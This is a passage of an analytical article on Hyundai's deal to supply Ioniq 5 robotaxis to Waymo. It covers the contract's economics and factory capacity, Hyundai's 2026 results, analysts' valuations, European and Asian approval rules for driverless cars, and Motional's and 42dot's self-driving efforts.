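| $50,000 | −$10 million | $200 million |
| $53,000 | $50 million | $350 million |

All of these numbers depend on assumptions, and Hyundai's real costs could be well above or below them. But under any contract of this kind, Hyundai spends money on the special version at the start and earns it back a few thousand dollars per vehicle. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, Hyundai could struggle to recover its development costs unless Waymo pays for them separately.

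The same car can also look profitable or unprofitable depending on how Hyundai divides its fixed costs. Take the hypothetical plant from earlier, with fixed costs of $900 million a year. If it builds 150,000 cars, each car's share is $6,000, and Hyundai makes $1,000 on a car for Waymo after subtracting that share. If the plant builds only 100,000, the share rises to $9,000 and Hyundai loses $2,000 on the car. In both cases, building the car leaves Hyundai $7,000 better off, before one-off costs. Muñoz didn't explain whether he was counting profit before or after fixed costs.

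If a car for Waymo replaced a hybrid that would have contributed $5,000, though, Hyundai would gain only $2,000 from the swap.

### How much of the factory would it fill?

Hyundai has not published the total number of robotaxis or the period over which it will build them. The table shows what share of the Metaplant's initial capacity of 300,000 vehicles a year the robotaxis would use under different assumptions.

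| Total cars | Over two years | Over three years | Over four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 50,000 | 8.3% | 5.6% | 4.2% |

Even an order for 90,000 cars over two years, close to the most that "tens of thousands" can mean, would use only 15% of the plant's initial capacity. The order's share will shrink if Hyundai expands the plant to 500,000 vehicles a year as planned. An order for 50,000 cars over four years would then use 2.5% of capacity.

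The two-year column also looks too optimistic. If Waymo grew as fast as its reported plan requires and got half its new cars from Hyundai, it would buy about 6,600 Ioniq 5s a year. That is 2.2% of the initial capacity, or about eight days of production at full speed.

If the plant built as many Ioniq 5s and Ioniq 9s each year as Hyundai sold in the United States in 2025, it would use 17% of its capacity. Also building 50,000 cars for Waymo over four years would raise that to about 21%.

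### Can robotaxis replace the lost sales?

Waymo's orders could replace the Ioniq 5 sales that Hyundai lost when the tax credit ended. An order for 6,600 cars a year would make up most of the fall of about 7,000 since 2024. An order for 50,000 over four years, an average of 12,500 a year, would more than cover the fall of about 10,000 since the record year of 2025.

But the plant had plenty of spare room even in the record year, and measured against that gap, robotaxis only soften the slowdown.

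The robotaxis would also be slow to make up for the cars Hyundai has lost since 2024. If Hyundai supplied a quarter of Waymo's new cars in 2027, that would be 3,300 cars, less than half of the shortfall.

Waymo's order would be an even smaller share of Hyundai's worldwide business. Hyundai sold 69,117 electric cars in the third quarter of 2026, according to 송. If Waymo bought 12,500 cars a year, it would add about 3,100 a quarter, or 4.5%. The reported $2.5 billion would come to $625 million a year over four years, about 0.5% of Hyundai's total revenue, or 1% if spread over two years. An order for 20,000 cars over four years would bring in 0.2%.

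Gasgoo wrote that the deal would deliver "a significant revenue boost", which seems inconsistent with those percentages. Its other argument, that the order would give Hyundai a stable outlet for electric cars, is stronger. Gasgoo also suggests that Hyundai could use data from Waymo's fleet to improve its own self-driving technology. Hyundai could learn how its batteries, doors and brakes hold up under heavy use, but it is less likely to get driving data, because the sensors and software belong to Waymo, which has little reason to give a rival its most valuable information.

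### One large customer instead of thousands of small ones

Hyundai doesn't need showrooms, television advertising or seasonal discounts to sell a fleet to Waymo. Waymo also presumably wants thousands of nearly identical cars, which are easier to plan for than a mixture of colours and trims.

송 reports that selling and administrative costs took 10.3% of Hyundai's revenue in the third quarter. At that average rate, they would come to $5,150 on a $50,000 car. Much of this pays for things Hyundai needs anyway, such as its head office. But if selling to Waymo avoided 40% of the $5,150, Hyundai could charge about $2,000 less and be no worse off. Discounts also cost Hyundai money. In its July earnings call, its finance chief, Lee Seung-jo, named higher sales incentives as one of the things that had hurt profits.

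A contract with fixed yearly quantities would also protect the factory from shocks like the end of the tax credit. Without a binding minimum, another freeway ban or a bad crash could cut Waymo's orders faster than any tax change.

A customer this big can also push the price down. A 5% discount would take $2,500 off a $50,000 car, more than a third of its contribution in the example above. Other carmakers want this sort of business too, and 金融界 reports that Rivian, Lucid and Stellantis have announced deals to supply Uber or other robotaxi operators. A ban on the Chinese-built Ojai would strengthen Hyundai's bargaining position.

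Wear is a less obvious risk. A robotaxi that drives 150 miles a day covers nearly 55,000 miles a year, several times as much as most private cars. Neither company has disclosed who pays if a battery or motor fails early. If Hyundai gives Waymo anything like an ordinary warranty, repairs could use up much of the $7,000, and a design fault would affect the whole fleet at about the same time.

### Hyundai's finances in 2026

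Hyundai could use the extra profit, because 2026 has gone badly. In January, it forecast sales of 4.16 million vehicles and an operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs, before interest and tax) of 6.3% to 7.3%. Gasgoo noted that operating profit in the previous quarter had already fallen 40% from a year earlier.

In the second quarter, fires at parts suppliers interrupted production of vehicles, including the profitable Genesis luxury cars. Lee Seung-jo said these supply problems had hurt the quarter's profit most, and that higher raw material prices had cost Hyundai about 200 billion won.

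Operating profit rose 5.5% in the third quarter to 2.68 trillion won, or about $1.9 billion, although revenue fell 3.4% and strikes disrupted Hyundai's Korean factories. Favourable exchange rates offset the strikes and weaker sales of older models, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor reports 5.5% rise in Q3 operating profit, beats forecasts* (2026). Lee's *Hyundai Motor's Q3 operating profit rises 5.5% despite external challenges* (2026) reports that hybrids also helped, rising to 18.2% of worldwide sales.

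Hyundai's third-quarter net profit still fell 24.2%, according to IANS's *Hyundai Motor Q3 net falls 24.2 pc on production disruptions, weak demand* (2026). Operating profit fell 17.7% over the first nine months of the year, according to 이데일리's *현대차, 3분기 매출 줄고 영업익 늘었다…영업익 2.6조(상보)* (2026).

With those results, Hyundai lowered its targets for the year:

| 2026 target | January | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
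| Vehicle sales | 4.16 million | 4.00 million |
| Operating margin | 6.3–7.3% | 5.5–6.5% |
| Investment in the car business | 17.8 trillion won | 16 trillion won |

The cut of about 158,000 vehicles is more than three times the reported Waymo order. The brokerage KB Securities estimated that strikes alone would reduce Hyundai's shipments by about 50,000 vehicles, as many as Waymo would reportedly buy over several years.

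The work would also add little to Hyundai's profits. In the worked example, 50,000 cars for Waymo would add $200 million, or $50 million a year if Hyundai built them over four years. By comparison, raw-material costs rose by about $140 million in the second quarter. An extra $50 million a year would raise Hyundai's operating margin by about 0.04 percentage points. Hyundai wants to raise that margin from 5.9% in the third quarter to at least 9% in 2030, and when it announced the target in August it cited hybrids and cost-cutting, as Lee reported. It apparently doesn't expect robotaxis to contribute much to the increase.

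### How do analysts value it?

Analysts spent most of 2026 arguing about the humanoid robot Atlas rather than robotaxis. Hyundai controls Atlas's American maker, Boston Dynamics, and excitement about the robot pushed Hyundai's shares to a record 783,000 won on 1 June.

Later that month, KB Securities valued the shares at 1.2 million won because Atlas might take an early lead in industrial robots. Yuanta Securities valued them at 690,000 won. It objected to adding the value of robots to that of the car business before the robots affected Hyundai's profits, according to 문 (2026), in *120만원이냐 69만원이냐"···현대차 목표가 로봇값 셈법 갈렸다*. In July, another analyst, Choi Tae-yong, raised his target to 840,000 won and called robotics the driver of the share price, as 성 (2026), in *'로보틱스 고도화' 현대차, 목표가 74만→84만원…에이피알, "美 매출 매분기 사상 최대" [株토피아]*, reported.

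Hyundai gave its schedule for the Waymo deliveries at its August investor day. The next day, NH Investment & Securities lowered its target share price for Hyundai because it had heard too little concrete detail about robots, according to *현대차 로보틱스 신사업 구체화 부재에 목표주가 하향, NH투자증권 “기대감 점점 낮아진다* (고, 2026).

By Monday 12 October, the shares had fallen about 60% from their peak, to less than 320,000 won. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor's tech bets face headwinds as core business loses steam*, reported that five brokerages had recently cut their price targets, including KB, to 700,000 won. Hyundai Motor Securities, part of the same group as the carmaker, cut its target from 630,000 won to 500,000. Later in October, 김 (2026), in *보스턴다이내믹스로 날아오른 현대차…목표가 120만→41만원 '급락' [공시 한 끗]*, described targets dropping from 1.2 million won to 410,000.

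Hyundai's shares kept falling after Semafor reported on 19 October that Waymo wanted 20,000 cars. On 12 November, they touched 264,000 won, 66.3% below the June peak. The company had been South Korea's third most valuable listed company early in the year but was eighth by the next day's close, according to 박 (2026), in *현대차, 시총 3위서 8위로 '털썩'···로봇 기대감 식고 본업마저 부진*. Strikes, tariffs and weak car sales were weighing on the price, so it isn't possible to tell from the fall what investors thought of the Waymo order, though it does suggest that the order was too small to change their minds about the company.

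Some analysts doubt that any new business could bring foreign investors back to Hyundai. Shin Yoon-chul of Kiwoom Securities pointed out in July that their share of the company had dropped from over 35% in January to below 25%. He told Lee that the reason for their return was "unlikely to be expectations for new businesses". On this view, Hyundai has to sell more ordinary cars first.

Kim Pil-soo, a professor of automotive engineering at Daelim University, also worries that Hyundai may fail to build its own software business. Supplying Waymo doesn't help with that, and it could make the problem more visible, because Hyundai would be building the body for a robotaxi whose software belongs to another company.

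As of 5 December 2026, no broker's separate valuation of the Waymo work had surfaced. As a rough estimate, the $200 million from the worked example would be worth about 1,400 won for each of Hyundai's roughly 200 million ordinary shares, before tax and without discounting for the wait of several years. By comparison, the shares rose by 3,000 won on 13 November, a fairly ordinary day.

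## Can the cars be used outside the United States?

Muñoz said in November 2026 that Hyundai would also export cars for Waymo, but 김's report of the remark gives no countries or dates. In August, Hyundai was aiming for services abroad as early as 2027. A foreign service with a few hundred cars looks possible by the end of 2027, but one with tens of thousands does not, at least in the European Union, where the only union-wide approval for robotaxis covers 1,500 cars of one type a year.

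Exports might not help the Georgia factory much either. Hyundai also builds the Ioniq 5 in South Korea, including the versions it sells in Europe. The Georgia-built car has an American charging socket and meets American lighting rules, so Hyundai would have to build a second version in Georgia or supply foreign fleets from Korea. Exports from Korea would earn Hyundai money but wouldn't use any of the Georgia factory's spare capacity.

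The Ioniq 5 also loses most of its price advantage abroad, because the American tariff on the Chinese-built Ojai applies only in the United States. In 2024, the EU added a duty of 18.8% on Geely's Chinese-made electric cars to the ordinary 10%. If those rates still apply, an Ojai estimated at $38,000 would cost about $48,900 in the EU after duties, slightly less than the $50,000 the press has estimated for Waymo's Ioniq 5.

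### What does European approval certify?

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars. In the EU, a national authority has to examine a model and grant it type approval, which certifies that it meets the rules for sale and road use. Approval from one EU country is valid in all 27.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires approval for a driverless car's driving system as well. The manufacturer must document how the system handles ordinary traffic, rare and dangerous situations, and failures of its own parts. The authority checks this evidence and runs tests. The manufacturer must also have a system for managing safety throughout the cars' lives and report how they perform in use.

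The car passes only if it is free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. Waymo would therefore have to show that its cars are no more dangerous than a taxi with a driver, but most of its evidence so far comes from American streets.

Waymo's operations fit the regulation fairly well. The rules cover passenger cars that drive themselves within a predefined area. A car may keep its driver's seat, as the Ioniq 5 does, provided it switches between manual and automated driving only when stationary. Remote staff may confirm a manoeuvre for a stopped car but may not drive it. The application form also has a place for vehicles that more than one company builds in stages, which would suit a car that Hyundai assembles and Waymo completes.

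Type approval doesn't give a company the right to run a taxi service, though. The regulation leaves member states free to control how driverless cars operate in traffic and in local transport, and doesn't require them to set aside areas for the cars. Even with EU approval, Waymo would need permission from the French authorities to carry passengers in Paris.

### Where does the limit of 1,500 come from?

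A table in the last annex of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) sets yearly limits for vehicles approved in "small series". The limit for M1, the EU's category for passenger cars, is 1,500. The M1 entry has no reference to automation, whereas the entries for buses and heavier lorries include a special allowance for fully automated vehicles. The EU therefore seems to have put robotaxis into an existing scheme for low-volume cars, and nothing in the regulation suggests that anyone calculated 1,500 as a safe number of robotaxis.

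The small-series scheme exempts vehicles from some of the ordinary approval rules, many of which assume a human driver. In return, the EU limits registrations of each vehicle type to 1,500 a year across the bloc, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The 2022 regulation describes the aim as a "progressive but quick introduction of the technology".

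For a total of *N* cars of one type, the shortest possible time is

years needed = *N* / 1,500

Under the EU's annual limit, Waymo would need nearly seven years to register 10,000 Ioniq 5s, more than 13 years for 20,000, and 33 years for the 50,000 mentioned in unconfirmed press reports. At full speed, the Metaplant could build enough cars to reach the annual limit in under two days.

Popa is right that Europe "cannot take these numbers" if they are in the tens of thousands, but the limit wouldn't restrict Waymo at first. Waymo has roughly 300 driverless cars for each American metropolitan area it serves, so 1,500 would be enough for five European cities of that size in the first year. Because the limit applies to new registrations rather than the total on the road, Waymo could have 4,500 Ioniq 5s in the EU after three years at the maximum, about as many driverless cars as it now has in the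 United States. It might also get a separate 1,500 a year for the Ojai, which would help Waymo but not Hyundai.

Nobody in Europe is close to the limit yet. The first European trial began in Zagreb on 8 April 2026 with about 10 cars, according to AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis*. The Chinese company Pony.ai runs the trial with Uber and the Croatian company Verne.

### Germany's own law

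Waymo aims to reach Munich in late 2027, Popa reports, under a law Germany passed in 2021 that allows Level 4 cars in regular service within approved areas. An operator needs a vehicle permit from the KBA, the federal vehicle authority, and then approval for the operating area from the state authorities, in this case Bavaria's. The operator must also appoint a technical supervisor, a person outside the car who can switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre. Charging passengers requires another licence under German transport law.

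German permission is valid only in Germany. Waymo couldn't use it to drive a passenger from Munich to Salzburg, about 90 miles away in Austria, and would have to apply again to open a service in Vienna.

The KBA can also grant EU small-series approvals for Level 4 vehicles once it has a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. It can therefore issue either a national permit that is valid only in Germany or an EU approval that every member state must recognise but that is subject to the yearly limit. It would make sense for Waymo to start with whichever is faster and deal with the rest of Europe later.

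As of 5 December 2026, there was no known public statement that the Munich cars would be Ioniq 5s. Waymo still has to validate the Ioniq 5 for driverless service in the United States, which could take until the middle of 2027. That would leave only a few months to prepare it for German signs, road markings and motorways.

### Is the EU about to lift the limit?

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been promising to lift the limit since 2022. Both of that year's regulations commit it to adopting rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024. Connected Automated Driving's *EU Type Approval rules for automated vehicles Level 3 and beyond* likewise described 1,500 as an initial limit, with a review after two years. In May 2025, the European Commission (2025) set out a new schedule for lifting the limit in steps, in answer to a question from a member of the European Parliament.

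| Promise | Made in | Position on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024 | 2022 | No such rules for robotaxis had surfaced |
| Lift the limit for automated valet parking in 2025 | May 2025 | The Commission did this in March 2026 |
| Lift the limit for other uses by 2026 | May 2025 | No act covering robotaxis had surfaced |

Automated valet parking means that a car parks itself in a car park after its driver has got out. The March regulation limits such cars to 30 kilometres an hour and adds tests for them, such as one with an object hidden behind a bend on a ramp. In the same text, the European Commission wrote that developments since 2022 had made large-scale use of fully automated vehicles possible, but the regulation allows such use only in car parks.

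In June 2026 the Commission backed a separate plan, for cross-border testbeds for autonomous vehicles. Ministers from 18 countries signed a declaration of intent in Luxembourg on 8 June, according to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026). electrive's *17 EU member states eye ‘cross-border’ autonomous driving tests* (2026) gives the number as 17, but 18 is probably right because the Commission lists the signatories by name. Germany, France and Italy signed, and Spain did not.

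electrive notes that the testbed declaration is non-binding, and a Commission paper for the ministers, Council of the European Union's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026), contains only a promise to "strive for mutual recognition of approvals". AFP wrote that the testbed would let companies avoid seeking approval country by country, which is the hope but goes further than the document. The initiative comes with €20 million for digital infrastructure and concentrates on public transport, freight and logistics. If the countries did recognise each other's approvals, Waymo could expand from Munich more easily, but the declaration would not change the limit of 1,500.

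In the most recent step, on 4 December, the European Commission published the results of a call to cities that want driverless passenger services. It received 39 bids, according to its *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities*. The bidders' difficulties included differing national approval procedures and the cost of keeping services going after a trial, which are more pressing for cities at this stage than a limit of 1,500 cars.

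The Commission's latest deadline is 31 December. It missed its first deadline by more than two years and its valet-parking deadline by about two months, so 2027 or later seems more likely for robotaxis.

### Should it?

The argument for caution is that every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a faulty update can send many cars into closed lanes in the same week, as Waymo found in California. A human driver who misreads roadworks endangers people at only one site. A yearly limit gives authorities time to read the reports on the first cars before thousands more arrive.

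A fleet of that size would also be big enough to produce useful evidence. If each car drives 150 miles a day, 1,500 cars cover about 82 million miles a year. If Waymo started with 1,500 cars and added another 1,500 at the start of each year, it would pass the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation in a little over two years. Europe would need more miles than that, because its roads are generally safer than American ones, which makes the human record harder to beat. Still, these figures suggest that regulators could judge robotaxis on European evidence within several years and raise the limit in stages.

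The industry's objection is mostly about cost. CLEPA, which represents Europe's car-parts makers, argued in its 2022 *European Commission to launch first EU type-approval regulation* for approval in unlimited numbers. Suppose adapting a robotaxi for Europe and getting it approved costs $30 million. That is $20,000 per car if spread over 1,500 cars, but $2,000 if spread over 15,000. A company that can't count on the larger number may stay out of Europe, and Europeans would then miss any safety benefit the cars bring.

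CLEPA also wanted less duplication in the cybersecurity rules, better protection for trade secrets and lighter duties to monitor and report on cars in use. Lighter reporting is hard to reconcile with lifting the limit, because regulators would rely on those reports to tell whether lifting it was safe.

### Britain, Japan and South Korea

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States, belong to the UN agreement under which countries that apply a regulation accept each other's approvals. Waymo could eventually use one approval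 of its driving system in all four markets, though it would still need local permission to carry passengers.

Britain is the closest of the three to having a Waymo service. AFP reported in June that Waymo, China's Apollo Go, and Wayve, which is working with Uber, were planning to launch trials in London during 2026. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than matching the average driver. The government planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services before then.

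The EU's limit doesn't apply in London, but Great Britain kept a small-series scheme with its own yearly limits. A car approved for London might not be legal in Belfast, because the EU's rules for driverless cars could make Northern Ireland's requirements differ from those in the rest of the UK, as the UK Government acknowledged in a 2022 memorandum.

British drivers sit on the right of the car and drive on the left of the road. The position of the steering wheel matters during testing, because a specialist on the wrong side has a poorer view of oncoming traffic, but it hardly matters once nobody is driving. The headlights also need changing, because lamps designed for driving on the right dip towards oncoming drivers in Britain and dazzle them. Hyundai already makes right-hand-drive Ioniq 5s in South Korea for British buyers, so Korea is the obvious place to build cars for London. Building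 them in Georgia would mean adding a right-hand-drive version to a line set up for American cars, for a first order of perhaps a few hundred.

Japan also drives on the left. It has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023, with a permit from the local prefecture's public safety commission. Waymo began road tests in Tokyo in 2025, but it plans to start service there with Toyota's Japanese-built bZ4X. Hyundai sells very few cars in Japan and has no obvious way to compete with the bZ4X.

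Cars drive on the right in South Korea, and Hyundai already tests its own robotaxis there. Since March 2025, Korean law has let companies buy Level 4 vehicles that pass a government performance certification, although the country has not finished its full safety standards for them. As of 5 December 2026, no date for a Waymo service in South Korea was publicly known. If Waymo did launch there, Hyundai would have little reason to ship Ioniq 5s from Georgia, because it already builds them in South Korea.

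## Why does Hyundai also run its own robotaxi company?

Hyundai Motor Group, which also includes Kia, wants its own driving software, and building cars for Waymo brings Hyundai only orders. The group controls Motional, which began carrying paying passengers in driverless Ioniq 5s in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026. It is also developing a driving system for the cars it sells to the public. Hyundai failed a state-run driving test in South Korea on the day Motional opened its driverless service.

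### How Motional got here

Motional grew out of nuTonomy and Ottomatika, two self-driving start-ups with roots at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University (George, 2026, *Hyundai Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Service*). The parts supplier Aptiv came to own both and formed a $4 billion joint venture with Hyundai in 2020.

In 2022 Motional began offering Ioniq 5 rides to Uber customers in Las Vegas, with an operator behind the wheel. Motional said it aimed to open a driverless service to the public in 2023. Instead its losses mounted, and in 2024 Aptiv stopped funding it. Hyundai spent roughly $1 billion, partly to fund Motional and partly to buy shares from Aptiv. Motional still halted its commercial service and cut about 40% of its staff, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026).

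Laura Major, then Motional's technology chief and now its chief executive, told George that the company could have built a safe driverless system. But she said the technology was "not cost-efficient enough to create a profitable business" and didn't transfer easily to new cities. Outsiders can't check her safety claim, because Motional had not yet opened a driverless service to the public.

Hyundai kept funding Motional after General Motors gave up on Cruise, and Ford and Volkswagen gave up on Argo AI. Motional returned to Uber on 13 March 2026, again with operators in the cars, and promised to remove them by the end of the year. It did so four weeks early, about three years after its original target.

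### From written rules to learned driving

Motional also changed how its cars decide what to do. Under the older method, one program identifies the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, and a third picks a path using rules that people wrote. For example, a rule might allow a left turn across traffic only if the next oncoming vehicle is at least six seconds away. Engineers can read such a rule and see why the car waited, but they have to think of each situation in advance. A new city brings new situations and needs a new detailed map.

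In the newer "end-to-end" method, a neural network learns to drive from recordings. Suppose *xᵢ* is what the sensors recorded at one moment and *aᵢ* is what a good driver did with the steering and pedals. If *f*(*xᵢ*) is what the network would have done, a simple form of training adjusts the network to reduce

total error = Σ (*f*(*xᵢ*) − *aᵢ*)²

The network learns to make left turns from thousands of examples, not from a hand-written rule. Much of what it learns in Las Vegas should also apply in Pittsburgh. Major called this "an a-ha moment" for Motional, since moving between cities had been one of its main problems.

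The formula also suggests that the method is weak on rare situations. A situation that appears in one recording out of a million adds very little to the total error, so training may barely correct the network's mistakes there. *광주서 자율주행차 200대 달린다⋯"E2E 전환·데이터 확보 서둘러야* (설, 2026) reports that Lee Ki-beom, a professor at Gachon University in South Korea, raised this problem at a forum in August. He added that a network can learn the wrong behaviour from incomplete data, such as pictures of faded lane markings. He proposed putting many more cars on the road, because hundreds of them can learn from one car's accident.

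Motional now combines learned models with written rules, hoping the combination will handle the rare cases. The Korea Daily's *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026) says robotaxi companies often keep separate rules because their cars have no driver to step in, and it describes Waymo's approach in similar terms. The change therefore helps Motional catch up but doesn't obviously give it an advantage.

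### What opened in Las Vegas

Passengers who order a regular Uber may get a driverless Motional car at the usual fare. They can't insist on one, but a setting in the app improves their chances, and they can decline if they prefer a human driver. The cars serve the Strip's casino pickup zones, downtown venues, and some shopping and residential districts. Dnistran reports in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* that they run from noon to 10 p.m. every day.

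Motional has not given an exact number of cars. Dnistran describes "a handful", which makes the service tiny beside Waymo's:

| | Motional | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless cars | A handful in passenger service | 4,488 |
| Metropolitan areas with driverless service | 1 | 15 |
| Public rides | Over 130,000 in total by March 2026 | Over 500,000 a week |
| Experience | Over 1 million test miles in Las Vegas | Over 270 million driverless miles |

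Waymo gives as many rides in two days as Motional had given in total by the time of *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026). The mileage figures aren't quite comparable, because Motional's pilot cars had operators who could take over. One million miles is also far too few to draw conclusions about fatal crashes, which RAND calculated would take 275 million.

A Motional spokesperson told Dnistran that the company aimed to have hundreds of robotaxis in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026. That leaves four weeks, but the target includes cars for testing and development, so Motional could meet it with only a few dozen cars carrying passengers. It has no clear date for driverless service in Pittsburgh, where it does research.

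Motional's only driverless competitors in Las Vegas are Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Motional is also due to give a demonstration there in January, at the CES technology fair. Lee (2026) argues in *Motional's CES self-driving demo crucial to reviving market confidence* that a weak showing would deepen investors' doubts about Hyundai's self-driving plans.

### Software for the cars Hyundai sells

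Hyundai doesn't yet sell a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long stretches, as some General Motors and Ford models do. In September 2026 it set out a plan to change this at the headquarters of 42dot, its software subsidiary near Seoul. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group targets hands-free urban driving by 2029*, reported the schedule:

| Planned date | System | What the driver can do |
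| --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2028 | Level 2+, from the chip company Nvidia | Take hands off on motorways |
| Second half of 2028 | Level 2++, from Nvidia | Take hands off on city streets too |
| Second half of 2029 | Level 2++, Hyundai's own Atria AI | The same |

"Level 2+" and "Level 2++" are industry labels. In both, the driver must keep watching and remains responsible, which is the main legal difference from a Level 4 robotaxi.

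The Nvidia-based cars will have 10 cameras, one radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, according to Byun (2026), in *Hyundai’s 42dot to close gap with Tesla, Waymo in autonomous driving*. That is 23 sensors, as many as on Waymo's Ioniq 5, but none is a lidar. Hyundai can leave out the expensive parts because it expects a human to take over when the cameras perform poorly.

42dot is developing Atria AI, an end-to-end system, with Hyundai's vehicle-platform division and testing it in about 20 modified Ioniq 6s. When something unexpected happens, the car saves the data from the 15 seconds before and after and sends it to engineers to study and use in training. At the September event, 42dot showed video of Atria driving through Seoul with no obvious interventions. 최 (2026), in *사람 눈 대신 카메라가 본다…현대차 SDV 테스트카의 자율주행은[현장]*, pointed out that the company had selected the footage and that reporters didn't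 ride in the car.

Hyundai's larger problem is a shortage of driving data. 42dot has about 40 Ioniq 5s collecting it, each for at least 80 hours a week. At an average of 25 miles an hour, they would cover about 4.2 million miles a year. If each of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars drives 150 miles a day, Waymo covers that distance in a week. Tesla had collected data from an estimated 7 billion miles by the end of 2025.

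42dot says that Hyundai could pass its competitors' totals within five years of starting mass production. (Byun attributes the claim to 42dot's chief executive, Park Min-woo, and Lee to Jeong Seong-gyun, who leads one of its teams.) The idea isn't absurd, because Hyundai and Kia sell more than 7 million cars a year. If *k* cars with the system go on sale each year and each drives *m* miles a year, then after *n* years

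total miles ≈ *k* × *m* × *n*² / 2

If 5% of the group's cars had the system and each drove 8,000 miles a year, they would drive 35 billion miles in five years. That is five times Tesla's total at the end of 2025, but Tesla will have added many more miles by then. Owners would also have to let Hyundai collect the data. And recordings of people driving can't show how the system would have driven without them, while Waymo gets that information from every driverless trip.

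### Can Motional help with private cars?

Major hopes that Motional's technology will eventually be "on everybody's own car". If that happens, Hyundai's spending on robotaxis will also have helped develop technology for the millions of cars it sells.

Jeon Byung-wook, who runs a self-driving research centre at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, doubts that the software will transfer so easily. He told The Korea Daily that the AI models for the two kinds of car are "fundamentally not shareable", because engineers build each one around its sensors. Motional's robotaxi has more than 30 sensors, including lidars that would add too much to the price of a family car. Engineers can't simply take a model trained to rely on lidar and use it in a car that has none.

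Tesla is a counterexample to Jeon's objection, since it is developing its robotaxi with the same hardware and AI as its private cars. The objection therefore depends on the choice of sensors. The group plans to standardise the sensors of Hyundai, Kia, 42dot and Motional around Nvidia's design, which would at least make their recordings easier to share. But as long as Motional needs lidar and private cars don't have it, the group will probably end up with two related systems.

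Motional's part in the Nvidia partnership is still vague. In *Hyundai Motor, Kia and NVIDIA Expand Strategic Partnership for Next-Generation Autonomous Driving* (2026), Hyundai Motor and Kia promised only to "advance discussions" about Nvidia technology for Motional's robotaxis, and said a separate agreement would settle the details of the whole partnership.

### The failed test in Gwangju

Hyundai also wants to extend Atria to Level 4, and it planned to try this in Gwangju, in south-western South Korea. In April 2026 the transport ministry chose Hyundai and two smaller companies, Autonomous A2Z and RideFlux, to test 200 cars across the whole city, which covers about 500 square kilometres (The Korea Times, 2026). The industry saw the trial as a test of 42dot's technology and of Hyundai's chances of catching Tesla, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Autonomous Driving Demonstration in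 Gwangju Begins This Year*.

The first car started work on 30 November. Two days later Hyundai failed a driving evaluation by the Korea Automobile Testing & Research Institute, a state body, and had to postpone its field tests. Lee (2026) gives the only known account, in *Hyundai's 2-track self-driving bid risks losing control of software future*, but doesn't explain why Hyundai failed or when it can try again.

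It is hard to know how much the failure matters without knowing the reason for it. Hyundai had said its Gwangju cars would run on Atria, the system it wants to sell in 2029, so the failure may reflect badly on that system. But it could also have come from a fault that engineers can fix in a week. *Gwangju to launch real-road autonomous car trial* (Ko, 2026) reports that the trial's rules were already cautious, with safety drivers on board until the middle of 2027.

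The lost data matters little. If Hyundai had a third of the 200 cars and each averaged 15 miles an hour over the planned ten-and-a-half-hour day, it would lose about 320,000 miles of driving from a month's delay. On the earlier assumption, Waymo drives that far in about half a day. The failure probably hurts Hyundai's reputation more than its data collection, especially as the government had aimed to have 120 cars running in the city by the end of the year.

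### Is Hyundai giving away the valuable part?

Hyundai earns money once on each Ioniq 5 it builds for Waymo. If Waymo pays $50,000 for the car and then sells 18 rides a day at an assumed $20 each, it takes in about $131,000 a year, or $657,000 over five years. The $50,000 is less than 8% of those fares. Most of the rest isn't profit, because Waymo has to cover depots, charging, insurance and staff. But Waymo also controls the prices, the software and the relationship with customers.

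It probably keeps the driving data too, though neither company has published the contract's terms on data.

| Car | Driving software | Who probably keeps the driving data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's Ioniq 5 | Waymo | Waymo |
| Motional's Ioniq 5 | Motional | Motional |
| Hyundai with Nvidia's system | Nvidia | Hyundai, perhaps shared with Nvidia |
| Hyundai with Atria AI | Hyundai | Hyundai |

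Korean critics worry that Hyundai could lose control of its future software, though those in Lee's December article are talking about Nvidia. One industry official called Nvidia's platform a pragmatic way to gain time for Atria, but warned that foreign rivals could make greater advances in the meantime. The official also thought Hyundai's factories and sales network would let it spread a good system quickly once it had one.

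The worry applies even more to the Waymo cars. With Nvidia, Hyundai still sells the car to its own customer, and it has said it will use the fleet's data to train its own models. It gets neither benefit from Waymo.

Min Kyoung-wook, a researcher at South Korea's state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, said in October 2025 that Hyundai would need "considerable time to catch up" with Waymo and Tesla. He attributed their lead to hundreds of millions of kilometres of real driving, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai hits a pothole on the road to robotaxis* (2025). Hyundai can't easily get that experience at home. Financial News (2026) reported that all self-driving cars in South Korea had covered a combined 13.06 million kilometres, about a twelfth of Waymo's total. The transport ministry blamed limited test routes, restrictions on using raw video, and a lack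 of money and infrastructure.

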